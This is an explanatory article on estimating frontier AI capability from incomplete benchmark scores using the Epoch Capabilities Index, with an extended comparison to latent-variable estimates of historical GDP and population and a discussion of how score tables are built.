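# Estimating the capability of frontier AI models from mixed benchmark scores and compute records

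## What it means to estimate capability from test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers and outside testers run AI models on benchmarks and publish the scores, usually as percentages. These scores make up much of the public record of how fast AI is improving. Capability estimation is the attempt to use them to place AI models on a single scale, so that people can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no one ran both on the same benchmark. It relies on a statistical model, which is a set of equations relating the scores to capability, which people can't observe.

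### Why one benchmark is not enough

Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American high-school competition. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, also scored 1% on the competition problems, so the two models would seem equally capable on that benchmark alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

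Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that strong models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held up relatively well. It was finished at the end of 2023, and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models only really saturated it in the winter of 2025. By May 2026 he was saying the same of many classic tests in science, maths and coding, in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*

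In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common benchmark saturation is. For each of 60 language-model benchmarks, they compared the gap between the first and fifth highest scores with the gap that chance alone could produce. Their index rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated, but that count depends heavily on how the index treats test size. It discounts size so that a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as though it had 100. When they removed the discount, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index also rises when the top five models are stuck at similar low scores, even though the test still has room to measure improvement. The results therefore support the conclusion that a large share of well-known benchmarks no longer separate the best models, but not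 that exactly half do.

Most pairs of a model and a benchmark also have no public score. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks in May 2026. They found scores for 4,493 of the 59,408 possible pairs, or 7.6%. Even after they merged duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, only 23.3% of the remaining pairs had scores.

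Averaging whatever scores exist doesn't give a useful estimate of capability, because the average depends on which benchmarks a model was tested on. In Epoch AI's data for three maths benchmarks, GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting has 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, an average of 56%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, has a much higher average, 84%, because its only score is on GSM8K, the easiest of the three.

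### Scores as evidence about something unseen

Examiners faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Suppose Ana and Ben sat different maths exams, each with 30 questions, and both got 20 right. Ten of the questions appeared on both exams. Ana got eight of those right and Ben got five, so Ana got 12 of her other 20 questions right and Ben got 15 of his. Since Ana did better on the shared questions, Ben's higher score on the rest suggests that his other questions were easier. Ana is therefore probably the stronger student, despite the equal totals.

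The student with the higher score is probably more able, but on ten questions like these, luck alone would make the scores of two equally able students differ by three or more about one time in four. A sensible examiner would therefore report a best guess and a range for each student.

Mathematical ability is a latent trait here, meaning that people can't observe it directly and must infer it from several imperfect measurements. Each of these measurements, such as an exam result, is called an indicator. For AI models, capability is the latent trait and benchmark scores are the indicators.

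Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI researchers routinely report a score on a maths benchmark as if it were mathematical ability. The two can differ because a model may have seen the test questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, or a developer may publish only the flattering results. Kearns proposes using many benchmarks, since errors in separate measurements should tend to cancel.

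That works for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as a bad answer key, but not for errors that all the indicators share. If a developer trains a model to do well on well-known benchmarks in general, all the scores rise together, and an estimate from a hundred scores will be as wrong as one from ten, but with a narrower confidence interval.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the most developed public attempt to do for AI models what the examiner did for Ana and Ben. It grew out of the statistical framework of Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded, and Epoch refits it as new scores arrive. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, each with at least four benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.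 Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index at 166, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. These values are meaningful only relative to one another. For example, GPT-6 Astra stood 16 points above GPT-5, which is four-fifths of the distance between the two reference models.

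Using one number per model is reasonable mostly because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across subjects that seem unrelated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. There may be a general factor behind the scores, something like IQ in people, or AI companies may work on every subject before every release, so that scores improve together. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, but they assumed it could, both for simplicity and to see how well the assumption would work.

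### From capability to expected score

The ECI borrows its central equation from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. In Epoch AI's version it reads:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

*Expected score* is the fraction of marks, between 0 and 1, that the equation predicts a given model will get on a given benchmark. Actual scores will scatter around it.

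*Capability* belongs to the AI model. Each model has one value, the same for every benchmark, and this value is its ECI.

*Difficulty* is a property of the benchmark, measured on the same scale as capability. It is the capability at which a model should score 50%, because when the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 1). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short article on the paper of the same name, compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have Elo ratings.

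Each benchmark also has a *slope*, which sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch lets the slope vary between benchmarks, whereas the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, fixes it at 1 for every item (*Artificiality's First Exam*, 2026).

*Exp* is the exponential function. It makes the relation an S-shaped curve, flat near 0%, steepest at 50% and flat again near 100%. The flat ends represent the limited range of every benchmark.

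When applied to an exam, the equation normally gives the probability that a student gets a single question right. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as the question. Ho and colleagues explain that the slope then reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so the curve is steep. The curve is shallower when the tasks range from easy to very hard, because scores rise gradually as models become more capable.

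Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about working out a rule from a few coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
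| 150 | 59% | 72% |

(Epoch presumably used unrounded slopes. Anyone who redoes the sums with 0.21 will get 24% for the first ARC-AGI figure.)

To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs 34.7 more points of capability on WeirdML and 13.2 on ARC-AGI. In the equation, the natural logarithm of the odds equals slope × (capability − difficulty), where the odds are the expected score divided by the expected shortfall. The odds are 1 to 4 at 20% and 4 to 1 at 80%, which is a 16-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77, so the required increase in capability is 2.77 divided by the benchmark's slope.

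ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes better between models near 145, where one point of capability changes the expected score by about five percentage points, compared with two on WeirdML. WeirdML is better for more capable models. For two models at 165 and 170, the equation predicts scores of 83% and 88% on WeirdML but 98% and 99% on ARC-AGI, a gap too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. Because the same gain in capability changes scores by different amounts depending on the benchmark and the model's starting capability, percentages alone can't be used to measure progress.

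An evaluator who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can also use the equation to calculate a model's capability from its score. At the start, however, all three quantities are unknown, so the fit has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. This is possible only because the sets of benchmarks that different models took overlap, as Ana's and Ben's papers did.

### Prior, posterior and credible interval

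The current ECI is Bayesian, which means it assigns a probability to each possible value of every unknown quantity. The prior is the set of probabilities before using the data, and the posterior is the set updated with the data.

As a simplified example, suppose a new model's capability must be 135, 145 or 155, and the prior gives each value a one-in-three chance. A tester draws one ARC-AGI task at random, and the model solves it. By the equation, a model at 135 would solve it about 10% of the time, a model at 145 about 48% of the time and a model at 155 about 88% of the time. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching figure, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives posterior probabilities of 7% for 135, 33% for 145 and 60% for 155. If the model solves a second random task, the same step gives 1%, 23% and 76%, so 155 becomes more likely but still isn't certain.

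In the real fit, capability can take any value in a wide range, so the posterior is a smooth curve. A credible interval is a range of values that contains a stated share of the probability. For each model, Epoch AI reports the posterior mean and a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval because Epoch fixed their values by hand at 130 and 150. Every other model's interval therefore describes its position relative to that pair. If either reference model's scores are unrepresentative in some way, the whole scale stretches or shifts, and the distortion does not show in the two fixed values.

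A 90% credible interval contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right, but this model rests on an assumption that its inventors call false. An interval can be narrow because the evidence is good or because the equations omit a way the evidence could mislead, such as training aimed at benchmarks in general, which would raise every score together.

Political scientists have faced a similar problem in estimating historical national income, which, like AI capability, is a latent trait (one that can't be observed directly). Nobody can measure the national income of 1700, and the surviving estimates conflict, so they fitted a statistical model to all the sources together and used it to estimate a yearly figure for each country, with an interval. The indicators of AI capability are also partial and conflicting, and estimates of training compute (the amount of arithmetic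 used to make a model) are a possible extra source alongside the scores. Can a method built for historical national statistics give AI models one capability measure with accurate intervals? At a minimum, about nine in ten of the 90% intervals would have to contain the true value, which nobody will ever be able to look up.

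## How income and population since 1500 were estimated from conflicting sources

Fariss, Crabtree and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Estimation of GDP, GDP per capita, and Population*, set out the first version of the method. They wanted yearly figures for gross domestic product (GDP), which is the value of everything a country produces in a year, for population, and for GDP per capita, which is the first divided by the second. Political scientists use these figures constantly and usually treat them as exact. Fariss, Anders and colleagues (2022), in *New Estimates of Over 500 Years of Historic GDP and Population Data*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, extended the estimates to 2018 and gave a reason to stop treating them that way: the link between economic development and political repression came out weaker once they allowed for uncertainty in the figures. V-Dem, a database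 on democracy, now distributes the estimates from 1789 onwards with their standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre and 95% within two.)

The 2017 preprint includes its code, so readers can compare the equations in the text with what the authors ran. The equations and the code differ in some important places.

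### Sixteen series from eight sources

The indicators are five series for GDP, six for GDP per capita and five for population. Many come from Angus Maddison, an economist who compiled figures for most of the world's countries, and from the project that continued his work.

| Source | What it measures | Years used | Countries | Price units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | GDP, population | 1500–2008 (GDP), 1500–2010 (population) | Worldwide | 1990 international dollars |
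| Maddison Project | GDP per capita | 1500–2010 | Worldwide | 1990 international dollars |
| Gleditsch | All three | 1950–2011 | Worldwide | 2005 prices |
| World Bank | All three | 1960–2015 | Worldwide | 2010 US dollars |
| Broadberry and Klein | All three | 1870–2001 | Europe, United States | 1990 international dollars |
| Bairoch | Gross national product (GNP), total and per capita | 1830–1973 | Europe | 1960 US dollars |
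| Broadberry | GDP per capita | 1500–1850 | Britain, Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Japan, China, India | 1990 international dollars |
| Correlates of War | Population | 1816–2001 | Worldwide | None |

(International dollars adjust for differences in price levels between countries.)

The sources overlap heavily after 1950 but hardly at all before 1816. The only figures from before 1816 that don't come from Maddison or the Maddison Project are 51 from Broadberry, covering seven countries. For most of the world, then, the sources conflict only in the last two centuries.

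Fariss and colleagues removed linearly interpolated figures wherever the source flagged them. They also removed the figures they could identify as copied from Maddison in the datasets by Gleditsch and by Broadberry and Klein. They could not do the same for Maddison's own figures, because his dataset doesn't record where each number came from. They kept World Bank population figures for the years between censuses because they didn't know when each country had held its censuses.

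### The equations

All the figures enter the model as natural logarithms, so that equal percentage changes become equal distances. The first equation connects each figure to the latent value it is supposed to measure:

log of a source's figure = source's offset + latent value + error

The *latent value* belongs to one country in one year. There is one for GDP, one for population and one for GDP per capita.

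Each source has an *offset*, which converts units and is the same for every country and year. The World Bank reports population in individual people and Maddison reports it in thousands, so the World Bank's offset should be higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Offsets also convert between dollars of different years.

In the general form of this equation, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a slope multiplies the latent value. Fariss and colleagues set every slope to 1, so they assume that when a country's GDP rises by 10%, every source's figure also rises by 10%, apart from error.

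Each figure's *error* is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The model uses one spread of errors for all the GDP series, one for all the population series and one for all the per capita series, even though some sources are better than others. Maddison's figure for a country's GDP in 1600 therefore carries the same weight as the World Bank's figure for 2010.

The second equation links the years:

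latent value this year = latent value last year + change

For both GDP and population, the model treats each year's value as the previous year's value plus a change drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Fitting the model also estimates how large these changes typically are. For a country's first year in the data, which has no previous year, the model uses a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Because each year is linked to the one before, a year with no figures still gets an estimate, and a figure for 1850 helps narrow down the value for 1849.

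GDP per capita needs no equation of this kind, because the model calculates it from the other two:

latent GDP per capita = latent GDP − latent population

Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the original numbers. A figure for population and a figure for GDP per capita therefore help estimate GDP, even in a year when no source reports it.

The output is a prediction interval for every source, country and year, in the source's own units. For example, one interval gives a range for what Maddison would have reported for a given country and year. These intervals are wider than credible intervals for the latent value alone because they include each source's reporting error.

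### A gap in the record: Ghana

Ghana first appears in the data in 1820, and the standard series for its colonial period are so sparse that they miss a major cocoa boom. The second equation determines how quickly the interval widens when figures are this sparse. Yearly changes partly cancel out, so uncertainty grows with the square root of the time since the last figure.

Suppose that annual changes in GDP have a standard deviation of about 5%, a figure used only for illustration, and that historians know GDP exactly at the start of a 64-year gap. The table shows the size of the effect by giving the 90% interval as a percentage below and above the central estimate, first for a gap that ends in another exact figure and then for one that doesn't.

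| Years into the gap | Exact figure at year 64 | No later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8% to +9% | −8% to +9% |
| 16 | −25% to +33% | −28% to +39% |
| 32 | −28% to +39% | −37% to +59% |
| 48 | −25% to +33% | −43% to +77% |

Between two known figures, the central estimate grows at a constant rate. It doesn't show a boom followed by a slowdown, so the interval has to be wide enough to allow for one. The interval's width depends on the typical size of a yearly change, and the code estimates a single size for all countries and all five centuries. A colony in the middle of a cocoa boom was presumably changing faster than the average country, in which case its interval is too narrow during the boom.

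The economic historian Morten Jerven reconstructed Ghana's growth from 1891 to 1950 from British colonial records. Fariss and colleagues added his growth rates as a seventeenth indicator, with an extra equation that defines growth as this year's GDP divided by last year's, minus one. The boom then appeared in the estimates, which reproduced Jerven's figures. This shows how easily new evidence can be added to the model, but it isn't an independent test of the model because Jerven's figures were an input.

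Intervals for the early nineteenth century are wide even for countries with much better records. peacesciencer's *gw_gdppop* table of the 2022 estimates lists US GDP in 1816 as $28.0 billion with a standard deviation of $12.0 billion, or 43%. It lists the population as 9.16 million with a standard deviation of 0.69 million, or 8%.

### Coverage and checks

The 2017 estimates cover 35,299 country-years. Previously, 16,145 of these (46%) had no figure, and their estimates are based entirely on other years of the same country's history.

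The main check measures the share of the original figures that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. If the intervals were right and the errors followed a bell curve, the shares would be close to those in the first row.

| | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 68% | 95% | 99.7% |
| All 16 series | 86% | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| World Bank GDP | 63% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
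| Maddison GDP | 84% | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| Maddison population | 95% | 97.9% | 98.7% |

Fariss and colleagues read the 86% as a sign that the model reproduces the data well. It does, but too many figures are close to the centre, and 1.2% are more than three standard deviations away, about four times the expected share. A likely cause is that all the figures share one error spread, which a few wildly discrepant figures inflate, making the intervals around the ordinary ones too wide. For World Bank GDP, too few figures are close to the centre.

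A more serious weakness is that the model had already been fitted to these same figures. Where a country-year has only one figure, the prediction stays close to it almost automatically, whether the figure is right or wrong. The check also can't cover the 16,145 country-years with no figures, where the model was most needed. Some known figures could have been left out of the fit to see how many fell within the model's intervals, but the preprint reports no such test.

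The paper compares two ways of filling gaps by fitting the model once with the compilers' interpolated values and once without them. Leaving them out reduced the typical prediction error by 0.006 to 0.015 on the log scale, or roughly 1%, for all three population series where the comparison was possible. It made no detectable difference for Gleditsch's GDP and GDP per capita. So the model fills gaps slightly better than straight-line interpolation for population, but not detectably better for income.

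The authors also found that where four or five sources cover the same country-year, the World Bank's figures tend to lie above the centre of the prediction interval and the others below it. They suggest using this pattern to guide future research into how the sources differ. The pattern also suggests that one fixed offset per source isn't enough.

Other researchers have handled the early centuries differently. Hidalgo (2025) estimated GDP per capita for Europe and North America over 700 years from the birthplaces, places of death and occupations of hundreds of thousands of historical figures. His estimates explained 90% of the variation in known incomes held out of the fit, and he compared them with outside evidence such as urbanisation and body height in the eighteenth century. This is a harder test than Fariss and colleagues used, although the "known" incomes of past centuries are estimates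 too. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics Appendix* (2019), Müller, Stock and Watson started their data in 1900 because they doubted that earlier Maddison figures were consistent over time, and they excluded countries with less than 50 years of data.

### Errors that no source corrects

Many errors in national statistics push all the figures for a country in the same direction. An error centred on zero describes these poorly, although it is a fair description of a clerk's slips. Fariss and colleagues review several such one-directional errors before they present the model.

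Governments have reasons to misreport GDP. A high figure can win support at home and attract foreign investors, while a low one can attract foreign aid. The Chinese government appears to exaggerate its GDP to win support at home.

Statisticians also rely on outdated information about the structure of the economy. They survey it only in certain years, called base years, and use the results to weight each industry until the next survey. The United Nations and the International Monetary Fund recommend a new base year every five years, but in one study only 7 of 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa followed that advice. When Nigeria updated its base year, its estimate of GDP for 2013 rose by 89%, which means the old method had missed almost half of the economy as the new one measured it.

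The informal economy, which is unrecorded work ranging from bartering to drug dealing, is also hard to measure. It may be more than 40% of economic activity in some developing countries and about 15% in rich ones. Government services are difficult to value too, because most countries count what the state spends on them rather than what they produce.

The model can't correct errors like Nigeria's. The World Bank's offset applies equally to all countries, so it can't correct an error in one country's figures. Extra sources don't help either if they all take their figures from the same government. Fariss and colleagues suggest adding data on base years, the size of the informal economy and the quality of each country's bureaucracy, but their 2022 article leaves systematic errors of this kind to future extensions.

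### Sources that copy one another

*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) criticizes the underlying population data, specifically the figures in the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Economists have used the atlas ever since for populations as far back as the year 1. McEvedy and Jones were candid that they had "pulled the figures out of the sky" in some cases, though "not often."

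The atlas gives Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, because there were no useful data for Afghanistan before the twentieth century. Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Between the years 1 and 1000, the populations of 35% of countries grow by exactly the same percentage. Guinnane calls such cases "soft clones", because they look like separate observations but contain one guess. Some economists then made "hard clones" by dividing the atlas's regional totals among modern countries. One well-known dataset split the atlas's 12 African regions into 52 countries.

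Better evidence, where it exists, can also show that the guesses are badly wrong. The atlas implies that the population of England and Wales grew 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, but the historians Wrigley and Schofield, working from births and deaths, found a slight decline.

This matters for the latent trait model because Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps in his own data. Guinnane found that Maddison changed only 40% of the atlas's country figures for 1500, compared with 84% for 1850. The model uses Maddison's population figures from 1500 onwards and gives them the same error spread as modern census figures. A guess about Afghanistan's population in 1600 therefore gets an uncertainty interval suited to much better data.

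Copying causes a different problem where several sources overlap. Five sources might each estimate one country's population in one year with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the five has a typical error of 10% divided by the square root of 5, or 4.5%. A 90% interval then runs 7.4% either side of the average. A statistician who assumes independence will report that interval in every case below, but it will contain the true population 90% of the time only in the case in the first row.

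| How the five sources' errors are related | Typical error of the average | How often the "90%" interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.5% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 7.7% | 66% |
| All copies of one guess | 10% | 54% |

This example assumes the statistician knows that each source has a typical error of 10%. The problem can be worse in practice, because Fariss and colleagues have to estimate the spread of the errors, largely from how much the sources disagree, and sources that share errors disagree less. At a correlation of 0.5, someone who judged only by the disagreement among these five sources would report an interval of 5.2% either side of the estimate, and it would contain the true value half the time. Fariss and colleagues' model pools the spread across thousands of country-years, so a cluster of copied sources makes the intervals slightly too narrow for every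 country, including those with independent sources.

Some copying certainly remains after the data cleaning, though it is hard to say how much. The Correlates of War populations from 1919 onwards rely mainly on United Nations figures, and so do the World Bank's for most developing countries. The World Bank also calculates its GDP per capita from its own GDP and population, so its three series contain only two pieces of information, but the model counts them as three. The same may be true of older figures. In a post for Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong describes estimating world GDP by combining estimates of population and income per head. If a compiler does this for a single country, one population guess enters the model through both the population and GDP series. DeLong also notes that nearly all long-run estimates of world population are close together, and warns that this doesn't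 make them correct.

Crespo Cuaresma, Feldkircher and colleagues (2015) used a latent variable model to derive consensus GDP series from six editions of a single database, the Penn World Tables. Comparing editions can show how far revisions move the figures, but an error present in all six would look like agreement.

A standard way to handle related sources is to give them a common error term, so that the fifth copy of a guess adds almost no information. This requires knowing which sources are related. The 2017 model does not include a common error term.

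### What the method depends on

The first requirement is that countries persist. France in 1701 was much like France in 1700, so one year's figure is evidence about the next. An AI model, by contrast, may not change at all after its release. Some of the persistence of countries is artificial. Maddison's data include a unified Germany before 1871, which he assembled from its separate states, and separate figures for North and South Korea from when there was only one Korea.

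The sources must also measure the same quantity, in units that can be converted into one another. GDP mostly meets this requirement. Bairoch reports GNP, which leaves out what foreign firms produce in a country, but in 20 different years between 1830 and 1973 his figures had correlations of about 0.85 to 1 with other sources' GDP. Adding an offset oversimplifies price conversion. Bolt compares three ways of linking historical incomes to modern prices and checks them against independent benchmarks, because the choice affects countries' estimated incomes relative to one another. Guthmann (2025) points out that no economy has a long GDP series built with one uniform method. A single offset per source can't account for changes in method within a series.

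GDP equals GDP per capita times population by definition, so evidence about any two of them constrains the third. The preprint's text defines latent GDP per capita as latent GDP divided by latent population, which would be wrong for values on a log scale. The code correctly converts both values back from logarithms, divides them and takes the logarithm of the result, so the identity holds exactly for the latent values.

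In the published figures, GDP divided by population does not equal GDP per capita. In the table from peacesciencer, dividing the GDP of the United States in 1816 by its population gives $3,051 a head, while the table lists GDP per capita as $2,668. Most of the gap arises because the GDP figures follow the Penn World Tables and use 2017 dollars, while the per capita figures follow the Maddison Project and use 2011 dollars. Differences between the sources' offsets should produce a constant ratio, and the first number is 13% or 14% higher than the second in each year from 1816 to 1820.

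## Building the table of models and benchmark scores

A capability estimate starts from a table with a row for each AI model, a column for each benchmark, and scores in the cells. Whoever builds the table has to decide what counts as one model, which scores are reliable enough to include, and how to make them comparable. The statistical model is fitted only to this table, so it can't correct bad decisions made in building it.

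### What one row stands for

In the historical estimates, each row covers one country in one year. AI models, unlike countries, usually stay the same until their developers replace them, so a single row can hold everything testers learn about a model. Yearly figures for AI then require a separate step.

Different versions of a model can share a name, so grouping scores by name can treat two different models as one. In an earlier fit of Epoch AI's ECI, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.7 and the June 2023 version scored 122.2. The June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 and 133.6. On OTIS Mock AIME, the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 16% and the March 2025 version scored 38%.

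Even a single dated version of a model can get very different scores depending on how much it reasons before answering. Many recent models let the user control this, either by choosing an effort level such as medium or high or by capping the number of tokens (fragments of words) the model may use for reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning, and 47%, 53% and 58% with caps of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, which was far too hard for it, it scored 3% or 4% at all four settings.

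The example below uses scores from the same data, with one row for each setting. A dash means that the data contain no score.

| Model and setting | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no extended reasoning | – | 40% | 6% |
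| Claude Opus 4.1, up to 27,000 tokens | – | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | – | 87% | 25% |
| GPT-5, high effort | – | 91% | 27% |

In the current index, Epoch AI merges the settings and keeps the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what a model can do. The two Claude Opus 4.1 rows would become one row with 69% and 7%, and the two GPT-5 rows would become one with 91% and 27%. Epoch merges only models with the same name and release date, so the two GPT-4s stay separate.

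Merging a model's effort settings into one row helps when each setting has few scores. In the earlier data, OpenAI's o1 has an OTIS Mock AIME score only at medium effort and a FrontierMath score only at high effort. A merged row has both scores, while separate rows would each have only one of the two.

The disadvantage is that the merged row can combine scores that no single setting produced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best scores, for example, were 58% on OTIS Mock AIME with a 64,000-token cap and 4% on FrontierMath with a 16,000-token cap. Choosing the highest of several scores also favours scores that are high by chance. If a model is equally good at four settings and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest of the four will be about two points too high on average. A model with only one score has no such bias. Models tested at many settings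 will therefore look slightly better than they are.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that built its own version of the index, gives each effort setting its own row. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which studies how fast the price of a given level of capability is falling, also keeps the settings separate. A study of prices needs this because each row then measures what a model can do with a certain amount of reasoning, and so at roughly a certain cost.

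The rows for one model are not independent, because they share the same training, including any exposure to the test questions. A model with five settings therefore counts five times in the estimate of each benchmark's difficulty. Zhu gives each of a model's settings a proportionally smaller weight when calculating prices, but this doesn't correct the capability estimates, which are inputs to that calculation.

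The labels on the settings can also be wrong. Epoch AI tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, through the reseller OpenRouter. Amazon Bedrock, one of the companies hosting the model, did not receive the requested effort level, so the scores for low, medium and high effort came out the same. From three rows built from those runs, a reader could wrongly conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help GPT-OSS.

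Another option is to include each dated model version at one standard setting, such as the developer's default. This measures what an ordinary user gets, but it does not hold effort constant across companies, because OpenAI's "medium" and Anthropic's 32,000-token cap may not involve the same amount of reasoning.

The best score across settings is the most natural choice for tracking the frontier, since the frontier is the most that models can do. Picking the highest score introduces some upward error, but it is probably small compared with differences like the one between 22% and 58%. It is still safer to record every setting separately and merge the scores later, because nobody can recover the individual scores from a maximum.

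### Who ran the test

Epoch itself runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks on its current list. It takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards and for the remaining 14 from developers' own reports. FrontierMath counts as four benchmarks because it has an old and a new version, each with two difficulty bands. By Zhu's release dates, all the developer-reported benchmarks except Cybench, a cybersecurity test, came out before 2023. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch includes the developer-reported benchmarks to widen the range of difficulty, which makes the estimates more precise.

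Zhu took 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, mostly from Epoch's public database, and classified them by who had produced them.

| Who produced the score | Share of the 4,605 scores |
|---|---|
| Outside leaderboards | 33.9% |
| The model's developer | 26.0% |
| Epoch AI | 23.3% |
| Unattributed | 16.8% |

Zhu labels the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as "unattributed", but Epoch lists that benchmark among the outside leaderboards. The origin of these scores is therefore less unclear than the label implies.

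Developers' scores make up 40% of the 1,577 scores on the ten benchmarks that Zhu uses to link older models to newer ones, compared with 19% of the 3,028 scores on the rest. This is more worrying because, if developers' scores are too high on average, the error will be concentrated in the benchmarks that connect the two groups of models.

The evidence on whether developers' reported scores are too high is limited but fairly reassuring. Epoch AI measured the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55%, give or take 3 points, on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in how the two ran the test, but it could not identify the specific cause because testers often don't publish their prompts and settings.

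In a later comparison, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and found no significant difference between its own GPQA Diamond scores and the reported ones. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Seven of the eight reported scores came from the developers, and these averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. For the eighth, from Mistral, Epoch used an outside score that the company had endorsed. Because the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, the comparison could only detect gaps of at least about 4 to 6 points in any one model. It rules out large inflation on one well-known benchmark, but it does not cover scores that developers chose not to publish, which are a separate source of bias.

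### Versions, prompts and tools

Scores listed under the same benchmark name can come from different tests, most clearly when a benchmark has been corrected. Reviewers found errors in 43% of the problems in the main part of the original FrontierMath and 40% of those in its hardest tier. If a model has scores on both the original and corrected versions, Epoch AI uses only the corrected score. If it has only an original score, Epoch AI rescales it so that solving every problem without errors counts as 100%. For the main part, this means dividing by 0.57, so GPT-5's 25% at medium effort becomes 44%. This assumes that no model could get credit on a faulty problem.

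Such a correction also requires an error count, which few benchmarks have. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

On question-and-answer tests, the wording of the prompt seems to matter little for recent models. Epoch AI tested GPT-OSS on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and amounts of randomness in the model's output. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions, so chance alone could explain the spread.

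The choice of scaffold matters much more. A scaffold is software that gives a model instructions and tools and carries out its commands. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, changing the scaffold altered the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Comparing a score from a developer's own carefully tuned scaffold with one from a plain scaffold therefore compares the scaffolds as much as the models. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find the limits of what AI can do. A table for estimating frontier capability needs both kinds of evidence, so it should at least record which scaffold produced each score.

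The interface used to access a model can also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer. Epoch also encountered cut-off answers, empty answers and requests that a provider refused because of heavy traffic. These faults were more common with newer models, and providers fix many of them over time. A model's measured score may therefore rise after release because the service improves, even if the model stays the same. This makes a score from launch week somewhat suspect, especially for an open model that many companies host.

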